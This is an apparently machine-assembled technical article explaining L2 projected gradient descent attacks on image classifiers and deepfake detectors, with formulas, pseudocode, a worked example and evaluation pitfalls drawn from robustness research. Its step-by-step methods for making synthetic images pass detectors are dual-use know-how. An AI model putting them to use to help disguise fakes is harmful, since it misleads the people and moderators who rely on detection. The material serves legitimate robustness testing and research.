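# L2-norm projected gradient descent as an attack on image classifiers and synthetic-image detectors

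## The attack and the detectors it is tested on

L2-norm projected gradient descent (l2-PGD) is a method for changing an image classifier's answer by altering the image so slightly that a person usually sees no difference. The attacker repeatedly computes which small change to the pixels would push the classifier furthest towards the wrong answer, and makes that change. Whenever the Euclidean length (L2 norm) of the total change exceeds a fixed limit, the attacker shortens the change to that limit. Researchers developed the method on classifiers that sort pictures into objects or digits, and have since used it and closely related attacks against synthetic-image detectors, which classify images as real or synthetic.

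*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) includes an early example of an attack on a synthetic-image detector. The image was the Twitter profile portrait of Andrew Walz, a candidate for Congress in Rhode Island whom a 17-year-old had invented and Twitter had verified. The portrait came from a website that serves faces made by the image generator StyleGAN2. A leading detector of the day rated it 87% fake, but after Carlini and Farid added a perturbation too faint to see, the same detector rated it 99% real. (The caption doesn't state the perturbation's norm or budget.) Newer detectors have the same weakness. *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) uses a synthetic picture that spread on social media in 2023 and affected the stock market despite being quickly debunked. The commercial detector Sightengine rated the original 70% fake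 and a perturbed copy 91% real, although the perturbation was computed from a different detector's gradients.

### Images, norms and gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the size Carlini and Farid used, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total. This list is a vector x, a point in 150,528-dimensional space. A perturbation δ is another list of the same length, and the attacked image is x + δ. Some studies scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and others from 0 to 255, so a limit on the size of δ (the budget) can only be interpreted if the scale is known.

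Two norms measure the size of δ:

- L2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- L-infinity norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change made to any single pixel value.

The L2 and L-infinity norms can give very different measures of the same change to a picture. Turning one pixel from black to white, on the 0-to-1 scale, gives an L2 norm of √3, about 1.73, and an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible. Raising every value in a 224 × 224 picture by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit file can store, gives an L2 norm of about 1.52 and an L-infinity norm of about 0.004. The two changes have similar L2 norms, but only the white dot would be noticeable. An L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it across all of them, depending on which does the most damage. An L-infinity limit caps the change to each value separately,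 so all of them can change by the maximum amount at once.

The detector gives image x a score f(x), which is higher the more likely the image is to be synthetic. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts the score into a probability. The operator picks a threshold τ, and the detector labels an image synthetic when its score reaches τ. A threshold of τ = 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. If the percentages for the Walz portrait are sigmoid outputs, its score fell from about +1.9 to about −4.6, well below that threshold.

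The attacker finds the direction of such a change from the gradient of the score with respect to the input, ∇ₓf(x). The gradient consists of 150,528 slopes, one for each pixel value, that give the rate at which the score changes as that value increases. The attacker computes it by backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, but changes the image instead of the network's weights. Steps against the gradient lower the score of a synthetic image until it passes as real, and steps along the gradient raise the score of a real image.

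### Three families of detectors

The content of a good synthetic picture offers little evidence that it is synthetic, so most detectors rely on traces the generator leaves in the pixels. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, call these "subtle and easily perturbed traces" and attribute them to the generator's architecture. Frank and colleagues, whose detector Carlini and Farid also attacked, attribute one such trace to upsampling, the stage at which a generator enlarges a small internal grid to full size. This trace appears as a regularity in the picture's spatial frequencies. A small perturbation may be enough to hide or imitate a trace too faint to see, which is one reason to expect these detectors to be vulnerable.

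CNN-based detectors use a convolutional neural network, which passes small learned filters over the picture. Wang and colleagues' detector, which scored the Walz portrait, is a standard network called ResNet-50. They trained it on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single generator, ProGAN, and it also recognised the output of ten generators absent from its training. Corvi and colleagues later removed the downsampling from the network's first layer, because downsampling discards high-frequency detail that contains many traces of generation.

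CLIP-based detectors reuse CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a large model already trained to match pictures with text. Its image half is usually a vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into square patches and relates them to one another. UnivFD, by Ojha and colleagues, keeps CLIP frozen, uses it to reduce each image to 768 numbers, and trains only a single linear layer on top. Training so little makes the detector less likely to overfit to the quirks of one generator. Other CLIP-based detectors retrain the whole network.

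CLIP-based and CNN-based detectors draw on different parts of the signal. In 2024 De Rosa and colleagues removed fine detail from images with a low-pass filter. A CLIP-based detector performed best at a filter bandwidth of 0.2, while a comparable CNN-based one needed 0.3 to perform similarly. A later test without any attack also suggests a difference between the families. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, 2024, revised 2026) heavily degraded images with blur, downsizing, JPEG compression and noise. Accuracy dropped to 53.8% and 52.1% for their two CNN-based detectors, hardly better than guessing, and to 78.5% and 64.2% for their two CLIP-based ones. The gap between the two CLIP-based detectors is wide enough that family alone cannot explain how a detector behaves.

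Reconstruction-based detectors work on another principle, which Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, set out for latent diffusion models, the type of generator behind Stable Diffusion. Such a model does not produce pixels directly. It produces a compressed code, and the decoder half of an autoencoder expands the code into a picture. If one passes that picture through the same autoencoder again, it comes back almost unchanged, since it came from a code the autoencoder handles well. A photograph comes back with more distortion. The detector AEROBLADE therefore computes

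Δ(x) = d(x, AE(x)),

where AE(x) is the reconstruction and d is LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look. A low Δ means synthetic, so the detector score is Δ with its sign reversed. HFI, a refinement, subtracts the same quantity for a blurred copy, which leaves mainly the contribution of fine detail. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct and hardly affects real ones. These three need no training. DIRE, an older relative, runs the full diffusion process to reconstruct the image and then trains a neural network on the differences. The training-free detectors have no classifier for an attacker to differentiate, but the autoencoder and LPIPS are both differentiable, and that is enough for a gradient.

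### Access, direction of error and measures

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the detector's architecture and weights to compute exact gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and hopes it also works on the target. The surrogate may be crude. Carlini and Farid trained theirs on a million images with a much simpler procedure than the target's, and its error rate was about three times as high. In a query attack, the attacker submits images to the target and estimates the gradient from changes in its output. Mavali and colleagues allowed up to 500 queries per attack. Many papers call both transfer and query attacks "black-box".

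De Rosa and colleagues call fooling a known detector "little more than a classroom exercise", since in practice an attacker needs to fool detectors they do not know. The white-box test is somewhat more useful than that, because it establishes whether a damaging change exists within the budget at all, whereas a failed transfer attack may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match for the target. As Demchenko and colleagues point out, the distinction between known and unknown detectors almost disappears for training-free reconstruction detectors, because the person who generated the image with an open model already has the autoencoder, which is the essential part of the detector.

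A fake-to-real attack makes a detector accept a synthetic image as a photograph, which De Rosa and colleagues consider more dangerous in practice than the reverse. A real-to-fake attack makes a detector flag an authentic photograph as synthetic, which could help someone who wants to discredit it. A detector can be weak against one type of attack and fairly robust against the other, so an average over both may hide the weakness.

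Four measures recur in the experiments:

| Measure | Definition | Attacker's best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of images whose label the attack flips | 100% |
| Robust accuracy | Share of images still classified correctly under attack | 0% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random synthetic image scores higher than a random real one; 0.5 is chance | 0 |
| True positive rate at 5% false positives | Share of synthetic images flagged at the threshold that also flags 5% of real ones | 0% |

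The first two depend on the operator's threshold and can mislead when the detector was poor to begin with. Mavali and colleagues leave out the attack success rate because a high rate can reflect either a powerful attack or a detector that already did badly on clean images. AUROC needs no threshold, which suits training-free detectors because they come without one. But it depends on which images are perturbed. Mavali and colleagues perturb both real and synthetic images, so the two sets of scores move past each other, while Demchenko and colleagues perturb only the synthetic ones. The same AUROC in the two studies would therefore not indicate equally strong attacks.

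The true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate is the measure closest to what a moderator experiences. Carlini and Farid consider even a 5% false positive rate high, given how rare synthetic images were in circulation. If 1% of pictures are synthetic, a detector with that rate wrongly flags 495 real pictures out of every 10,000 pictures it checks, and catches at most 100 fakes.

### From the first adversarial examples to PGD

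Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images that a deep network misclassifies after a tiny, deliberate change. Finding the change with the smallest L2 norm that produces a wrong label is hard, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimiser. They found that the same change often fooled a second network trained on different data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced this slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount ε, according to the sign of the gradient. It works because thousands of tiny changes in the right direction add up. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes an L2 counterpart, "Fast Gradient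 L2", which divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking signs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the sign step many times at a small size, clipping every pixel value to within ε of the original after each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, recognised this iteration as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method of constrained optimisation. They started it from a random point near the image and popularised the name PGD.

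Mądry and colleagues also gave PGD a second job. They wrote the training of a robust classifier as one problem inside another:

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label, E for the average over the data, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the defence. PGD approximates the inner maximum, so the accuracy that survives PGD serves as a measurement of robustness. The measurement errs in one direction only. When PGD finds a damaging perturbation, one certainly exists; when it finds none, a better search might still succeed. Robust accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack flatters the model. One of their networks, trained to resist attacks on small photographs, kept 56.1% accuracy against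 the one-step method and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD, at the same L-infinity budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

That budget uses the L-infinity norm, as most do. Mądry and colleagues concentrated on this norm, which then-recent work had studied as a natural limit for adversarial changes, and ran L2-bounded attacks as an additional check. Most work on detectors has followed them. Eddoubi and colleagues, Mavali and colleagues, and Demchenko and colleagues all limit the change to each pixel value. So do *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026), which attacks five detectors at 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale, and *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), which uses sign steps against twelve detectors at once. De Rosa and colleagues are the exception among these studies, using L2-PGD to attack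 four CNN-based and four CLIP-based detectors.

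## The algorithm, step by step, for a two-class detector

To pass a synthetic image off as real, the attacker has to solve a constrained problem:

minimise f(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel value i.

The first constraint is the budget, which keeps the image within a ball of radius ε around x. The second keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image. A real-to-fake attack maximises f under the same constraints, so both attacks can be written as maximising s·f, with s = −1 for fake-to-real and s = +1 for real-to-fake. The threshold τ determines whether the final score counts as a success, but it is not part of the optimisation problem and does not affect the attacker's steps.

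### The loop

De Rosa and colleagues write each iteration as a step along the normalised gradient, followed by a projection onto the ball. With the starting point, the pixel limits and some bookkeeping added, the procedure is:

```
input: image x, sign s, budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

x₀   ← x, or a random point in the ball, clipped to [0, 1]
best ← x₀
for t = 0 to T − 1:
    g ← s · ∇f(xₜ)                       gradient
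    if ‖g‖₂ = 0: stop and report it
    u ← xₜ + α · g / ‖g‖₂                step of length α
    δ ← u − x
    if ‖δ‖₂ > ε: δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂        projection onto the ball
    xₜ₊₁ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1)             valid pixel values
    if s · f(xₜ₊₁) > s · f(best): best ← xₜ₊₁
return best
```

De Rosa and colleagues start at the unmodified image. Mądry and colleagues start at random points, which lets them repeat the search from different places. In a high-dimensional L2 ball, a point drawn uniformly almost always lies close to the surface, because the share of the volume within a fraction r of the radius from the centre is rⁿ, where n is the number of dimensions. For a 224 × 224 colour image, n = 150,528, and even r = 0.9999 gives a share of less than one in a million. A uniform draw therefore uses practically the whole budget on noise before the first gradient step, and later projections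 have to shrink that noise to make room for useful changes.

The last line of the loop matters because steps of fixed length can overshoot, so the final point may be worse than an earlier one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) reported that the PGD code in the four most-used Python attack libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point even if it failed to fool the model and an earlier one had succeeded. An evaluation with such code overstates the model's robustness.

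### A worked example

In a small example, a detector scores an image with two grey pixels, a and b, as f = 3a + 4b − 2.4 and labels it synthetic if the score is above 0. The image (0.6, 0.4) scores 1.0, so the detector labels it synthetic. The attacker has a budget of ε = 0.25 and a step size of α = 0.1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and its L2 norm is 5, so the normalised gradient is (0.6, 0.8). Each step against it changes the image by (−0.06, −0.08).

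| Step | Point before projection | L2 norm of the change | Point after projection | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.60, 0.40) | 0 | (0.60, 0.40) | 1.0 |
| 1 | (0.54, 0.32) | 0.10 | (0.54, 0.32) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.24) | 0.20 | (0.48, 0.24) | 0 |
| 3 | (0.42, 0.16) | 0.30 | (0.45, 0.20) | −0.25 |

After the second step, the score is exactly at the threshold, and the detector still labels the image synthetic. The third step brings the total change to (−0.18, −0.24), whose L2 norm of 0.30 exceeds the budget of 0.25. The attacker multiplies the change by 0.25/0.30 to get (−0.15, −0.20), and the detector now labels the image real. A fourth step would end at the same point after projection.

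No other change within the budget lowers the score further, because the minimum of a linear score over the ball is f(x) − ε‖∇f‖₂ = 1.0 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.25. A single step of length 0.25 would also have reached this minimum, and with T = 1 and α = ε the loop is the one-step Fast Gradient L2 method. Iteration helps only because the gradient of a real network changes from point to point. Short steps let the attacker recompute the direction along the way instead of following the initial gradient for the whole distance.

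### Why the step follows the normalised gradient

Close to a given point, the score changes almost linearly: f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g·d, where g is the gradient and g·d is the sum of the products gᵢdᵢ. Suppose the attacker wants to raise the score with a step d whose L2 norm is at most α. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

g·d ≤ ‖g‖₂‖d‖₂ ≤ α‖g‖₂,

and the two sides are equal only for d = α·g/‖g‖₂. This is the step in the loop. Under an L-infinity limit, the best choice is to push every dᵢ to α or −α:

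g·d ≤ α(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|), with equality for d = α·sign(g).

The L2 step changes each pixel value in proportion to its slope, while the sign step changes all of them by the same amount. Under an L2 budget, the sign step therefore lowers the score by less, and the gap is largest when a few pixels carry most of the gradient. In the worked example, where the slopes are 3 and 4, a sign step shortened to an L2 norm of 0.1 lowers the score by 0.495, only slightly less than the L2 step's 0.5. With slopes of 1 and 0.01, the sign step would lower it by 0.071 and the L2 step by 0.1.

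Dividing by the norm also makes the step size easier to choose. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, point out that a trained model is often almost certain of the correct class at the start of an attack. The usual training loss is then very low and can grow by several orders of magnitude during the search. The length of its gradient also varies, which makes it hard to find a suitable multiplier for the raw gradient. After normalisation, every step has length α. Mądry and colleagues give a similar reason for taking sign steps in their L-infinity attacks.

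### Projection and clipping

If the perturbation δ is outside the L2 ball of radius ε, projection moves it to the nearest point in the ball, which lies on the straight line from δ to the centre. This scales the whole perturbation by one factor, ε/‖δ‖₂, and preserves its direction. Projection onto an L-infinity ball instead clips each value to the range from −ε to ε, which usually changes the direction.

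Clipping then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This cannot push the image out of the ball, because each original pixel value xᵢ lies between 0 and 1, so clipping xᵢ + δᵢ either leaves it unchanged or moves it closer to xᵢ. No component of the perturbation grows in magnitude, so its norm cannot grow either.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, describe the same order, projecting first onto the ball and then onto the pixel range. For L-infinity, this gives the nearest point in the overlap of the two sets, because both are boxes with parallel sides. For L2, the result lies in both sets but is generally not the nearest point in their overlap. The general attack algorithm of Pintor and colleagues specifies a projection onto that overlap, which the two steps only approximate for L2.

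The worked example shows the difference if the image is (0.9, 0.1), with a score of 0.7. The second pixel can now fall by only 0.1 before it reaches black. The best valid point within the budget sets that pixel to 0 and uses the rest of the budget on the first, which gives (0.671, 0) and a score of −0.39. The loop with α = 0.1 settles at about (0.693, 0) and a score of −0.32. In every iteration, the attacker shrinks both components of the perturbation to satisfy the budget, and clipping then discards part of the second, so some of the budget remains unused. With α = 0.01, the loop settles at −0.38, because a shorter step goes less far past black and clipping discards less.

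An exact projection is not much harder to compute. It gives clip(x + δ/(1 + λ), 0, 1), where λ is 0 if the clipped change already fits the budget. Otherwise, λ is the one positive number that gives the clipped change norm ε, and repeatedly halving an interval finds it quickly. The shortcut is least accurate when pictures have large areas of pure black or white and when steps are long.

### Only one wrong answer

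An attack on a classifier with many classes can be untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. For a detector that only distinguishes real from synthetic images, the two are the same because there is only one wrong label.

An attacker on a two-class detector can vary the starting point but has only one wrong class to target, which removes an option that helps against ordinary classifiers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, compared an untargeted version of one of their attacks, started from five random points, with a targeted version that tried nine wrong classes in turn. On models for three photographic datasets, the targeted version produced lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases.

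Using the true label also matters more with two classes. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) found a published evaluation that had moved each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one. The model had already misclassified some images, and the attack corrected those mistakes. With a two-class detector, changing the label of a misclassified image always corrects it, because the only other label is the right one. In the loop above, the attacker should set s from the image's true origin.

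### Which quantity to differentiate

The loop uses the gradient of the raw score f. Most attack code instead uses the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given label. Other code uses the difference between two logits, the raw outputs that a network produces for each class. A detector with two logits fits the same notation, since its probability for "synthetic" is σ(z_syn − z_real), where σ is the sigmoid. Its score f is therefore the difference between the logits. For a synthetic image, the options are:

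| What the attacker does | Function to increase | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the raw score | −f | −∇f |
| Raise the logit difference in favour of "real" | z_real − z_syn | −∇f |
| Raise the cross-entropy of the label "synthetic" (untargeted) | log(1 + e^(−f)) | −(1 − σ(f))·∇f |
| Lower the cross-entropy of the label "real" (targeted) | −log(1 + e^f) | −σ(f)·∇f |

The four gradients differ only by a positive factor, which dividing by the norm removes, so every option follows the same path. The best point along the path is also the same, because each function rises whenever f falls. Differentiating z_syn alone gives a different direction because it ignores the change in z_real, which matters as much.

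With more than two classes, cross-entropy and the logit difference are no longer equivalent. The gradient of cross-entropy combines the gradients of all the logits, weighted by their class probabilities, while the logit difference involves only two logits. Croce and Hein ran PGD with different losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With momentum and a step size of a quarter of the budget, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the logit difference. On models trained for L2 robustness, they found that the losses differed only marginally.

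### When the gradient vanishes

The cancellation assumes exact arithmetic. When σ(f), the detector's probability that an image is synthetic, is very close to 1, a computer may round 1 − σ(f) to zero. The gradient is then zero, and dividing by the norm can't restore it to full length as it would a small gradient. The attack makes no progress, and a careless evaluator may mistake this failure for robustness.

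Yu and Xu calculated that the computed gradient of the cross-entropy with a softmax, which turns several logits into probabilities, is exactly zero once the largest logit exceeds the second largest by about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. In a two-class detector, that gap is the absolute value of f. In single precision, however, σ(f) rounds to exactly 1 at a score of about 17, so a program that computes the factor for a fake as 1 − σ(f) gets zero far below 103. The factor for a real photograph, σ(f), needs no subtraction and stays above zero for much more extreme scores. This difference in rounding alone could make a detector look robust to fake-to-real attacks and vulnerable to real-to-fake ones.

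Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a ten-class image classifier by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 iterations of L-infinity PGD with cross-entropy, at a budget of 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, after dividing all logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing by a positive constant never changes which logit is largest, so all four versions make the same decisions and are equally robust. Without rescaling, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone gave a much more accurate estimate of the classifier's robustness.

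Their full evaluation of the same model shows how large the error is. An improved version of PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67%, which suggests that the classifier is almost invulnerable. The same algorithm lowered it to 41.16% with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. Yu and Xu later measured the gaps between this model's two largest logits and found that most exceeded the single-precision limit.

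For a two-class detector, the attacker can avoid a zero gradient by differentiating f itself, which involves no exponentials. The targeted cross-entropy also works, because its factor σ(f) is close to 1 when the detector is confident that a fake is synthetic. Yu and Xu also describe smaller rounding errors that weaken attacks before the gradient reaches zero. In their two-class analysis, however, these errors affect only the common factor, so normalisation removes them.

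Pintor and colleagues suggest automatically flagging any image for which the gradient has zero norm or its computation returns an error. An attack can still fail when the gradient is non-zero, and Zimmermann and colleagues devised a broader test that happens to use two-class models. They keep all but the last layer of a network and draw random points well inside the allowed ball around one image and on the ball's surface. They then train a new last layer to separate the inner points from the surface points. Every surface point is then an adversarial example for the original image, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the real model.

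For eleven of thirteen published defences against L-infinity attacks, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test. For one defence, it found an adversarial example in only 4% of cases, because a bug let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the bug and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less. The test would need little adaptation for a synthetic-image detector, because most trained detectors end in a linear layer.

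### A loss that needs a third class

The scale-independent loss in Croce and Hein's experiment is the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). With the logits sorted from the largest, z₍₁₎, downwards, and y as the correct class, it is

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the ratio unchanged, so the large logits of an overconfident model do not shrink the ratio's gradient. But the denominator contains the third-largest logit, which a two-class detector does not have. Using the second-largest instead would make the numerator and denominator equal in size. The ratio would then be −1 for every correctly classified image and +1 for every misclassified one, and its gradient would be zero wherever it exists.

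No other formula can avoid this, because a loss that ignores a common shift and a common scale of the two logits can depend only on which logit is larger. That comparison is the detector's decision, and it gives the attack no gradient to follow.

The targeted version of the DLR loss replaces the denominator with z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2, so it needs four classes. The attack that uses this loss is one of the four components of AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's standard suite for testing robustness, which also targets nine wrong classes by default. A standard AutoAttack run therefore has to be changed for a real-versus-synthetic detector. An evaluator can present the detector's single score f as the two logits (0, f), reduce the number of target classes to one, and drop the DLR component, using the raw score as the loss instead. This substitution removes nothing an attacker needs, because multiplying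 f by a positive constant does not change its normalised gradient.

### Averaging over altered copies

Images on the internet have usually been altered before they reach a detector. To make a perturbation still work after compression, resizing or blurring, an attacker can average the loss over altered copies of the image in each iteration. De Rosa and colleagues include one such attack, the Robust White-Box Attack, designed for two-class deepfake detectors.

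The losses are no longer equivalent when the attacker averages over altered copies, because each copy has its own score and thus its own factor. Suppose a synthetic image has two altered copies, one with a score of +3, which the detector still catches, and one with a score of −3, which already passes as real. The raw score gives their gradients equal weight. The untargeted cross-entropy gives them weights of 0.05 and 0.95, so it focuses almost entirely on the copy that already passes. The targeted cross-entropy reverses the weights and focuses on the copy that the detector still catches. An attacker who wants every copy to pass should therefore prefer the targeted form, although the two forms are interchangeable on a single image.

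The same applies whenever an attacker sums gradients from several sources, such as several detectors, or many images when looking for one perturbation that works on all of them. Normalising the sum does not restore the equivalence, because the weights have already changed its direction.

### Looking for the smallest change instead

Instead of fixing a budget, an attacker can search for the smallest change that flips the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. The problem in such a minimum-norm attack is:

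minimise ‖δ‖₂, subject to a wrong label for x + δ and valid pixel values.

Rony and colleagues consider this the harder problem. In l2-PGD, a simple projection enforces the budget because the budget constrains only δ, but there is no such projection for a condition on the network's answer.

Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Rony and colleagues describe as the most effective L2 attack before theirs, replaces the condition with a penalty. For a fake-to-real attack with a threshold of 0, the attacker minimises

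‖δ‖₂² + C·max(f(x + δ), −κ),

where C sets the weight of the penalty and κ the margin by which the score should fall below the threshold. Each pixel value is a rescaled hyperbolic tangent of a free variable, so it always stays between 0 and 1 and needs no clipping.

C is hard to choose. In the worked example with κ = 0, any C below 0.08 is too small. With C = 0.04, the best trade-off is a change of norm 0.1, which leaves the score at 0.5 and does not flip the label. If C is too large, the penalty dominates and the attack tends to distort the image more than necessary. On images of handwritten digits, Rony and colleagues found that the best C ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, so the attacker has to search for it separately for each image, often over thousands of iterations.

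Their own method, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), is closer to l2-PGD. In each iteration, the attacker takes a step of length α along the normalised gradient and rescales the perturbation to a current radius εₖ. The attacker multiplies the radius by 1 − γ if the current image already fools the model, and by 1 + γ if it doesn't. The image closes in on the decision boundary, and the attacker keeps the successful image with the smallest perturbation. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes and achieved better results than Carlini and Wagner's attack, which took over 35 hours. In one of their targeted attacks, a perturbation with an L2 norm of only 0.7 on the 0-to-1 scale made the classifier label a dog as a microwave.

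A minimum-norm attack outputs a distance for each image. An evaluator can compute the attack success rate at every budget from these distances, but has to run l2-PGD separately for each budget. In the worked example, the distance is 1.0/5 = 0.2, so l2-PGD must fail at ε = 0.15, where the lowest possible score is 0.25, and can succeed at ε = 0.25.

However, the smallest sufficient change leaves the image on or just past the decision boundary, where a slight disturbance can undo the attack. For this reason, Croce and Hein left a minimum-norm attack out of their tests of classifiers with random components. l2-PGD uses the rest of the budget to push the score further, to −0.25 in the example. Carlini and Wagner's κ gives a similar margin but requires a larger change. A minimum-norm attack also needs a threshold to tell success from failure. Training-free detectors have no threshold, but l2-PGD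 can still attack them because it works directly on their scores.

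## What the distortion budget means in pixels

A budget of ε = 8 can allow severe damage to a picture or a change too small for an image file to store. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 8 spread evenly over a 32 × 32 colour image shifts every value by about 37 of the 255 steps between black and white. The shift is 5.3 steps in a 224 × 224 image and 1.2 in a 1024 × 1024 image. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead, the shift in the 224 × 224 image is only 0.02 of a step. To compare two published budgets, a reader therefore needs the norm, the pixel scale and the image size for both.

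### Average change and PSNR

The mean squared change (MSE) of a perturbation δ over d pixel values is ‖δ‖₂²/d. Its square root, the root-mean-square (RMS) change, is the amount by which each value would change if the attacker spread the perturbation evenly. An attack that uses its whole budget has

RMS change = ε/√d.

On the 0-to-1 scale, multiplying by 255 converts this to grey levels, the steps of an 8-bit image file.

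Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity in decibels. Its definition is 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value. On the 0-to-1 scale, M = 1 and the MSE is ε²/d, so

PSNR = 20 log₁₀(√d/ε).

Doubling the norm lowers the PSNR by 6 dB. Switching to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies both M and the RMS change by 255, so the PSNR stays the same. A reported PSNR can therefore help identify the pixel scale of an ε given without one.

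The table applies both formulas to budgets on the 0-to-1 scale. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Image | Number of values d | ε (L2, 0 to 1) | RMS change (0 to 1) | RMS change (grey levels) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 0.0090 | 2.3 | 40.9 dB |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.013 | 85.8 dB |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 3 | 0.0077 | 2.0 | 42.2 dB |
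| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 8 | 0.021 | 5.3 | 33.7 dB |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 16 | 0.041 | 10.5 | 27.7 dB |

A 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same average change gives it seven times the L2 norm. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 corresponds to 3.5 at the larger size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public ranking of robust classifiers, sets the L2 budget at 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For the much larger ImageNet photographs, it sets only an L-infinity budget, 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. It therefore provides no standard L2 budget for images of the size that De Rosa and colleagues or Carlini and Farid attacked.

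Many networks also rescale their input, which adds another possible unit for ε. They subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation σ, which for ImageNet models is usually 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue. If the attack code works on the rescaled values, an ε of 1 is only about 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale. Under an L-infinity limit, the programmer can correct for this by dividing the budget and the step size by each channel's σ. Under an L2 limit, the three unequal values of σ turn the ball into an ellipsoid, so it is simpler to attack the original pixels and treat the rescaling as the model's first layer. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification in DINOv2-based Few-Shot Anomaly Detection*, avoid the ambiguity by defining ε in pixel space for their attacks on a detector of manufacturing defects.

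### Converting between L2 and L-infinity budgets

For every perturbation,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The L2 and L-infinity norms are equal when only one value changes. When all d values change by the same amount, the L2 norm is √d times larger. For a 224 × 224 colour image, √d is about 388, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 norm of up to about 12.2. A perturbation that large has a PSNR of 30.1 dB. For CIFAR-10, the same L-infinity budget allows an L2 norm of up to 1.74, about three and a half times the L2 budget that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for the same images.

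An L2 budget of 12.2 allows every perturbation that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, but it also allows larger changes to individual pixels, such as turning 49 pixels from black to white. An L2 budget must be 0.031 or less to exclude everything the L-infinity budget forbids. Between 0.031 and 12.2, each budget allows perturbations that the other forbids. With an L2 budget of 8, for example, the attacker can turn 21 pixels from black to white but cannot shift every value by eight grey levels.

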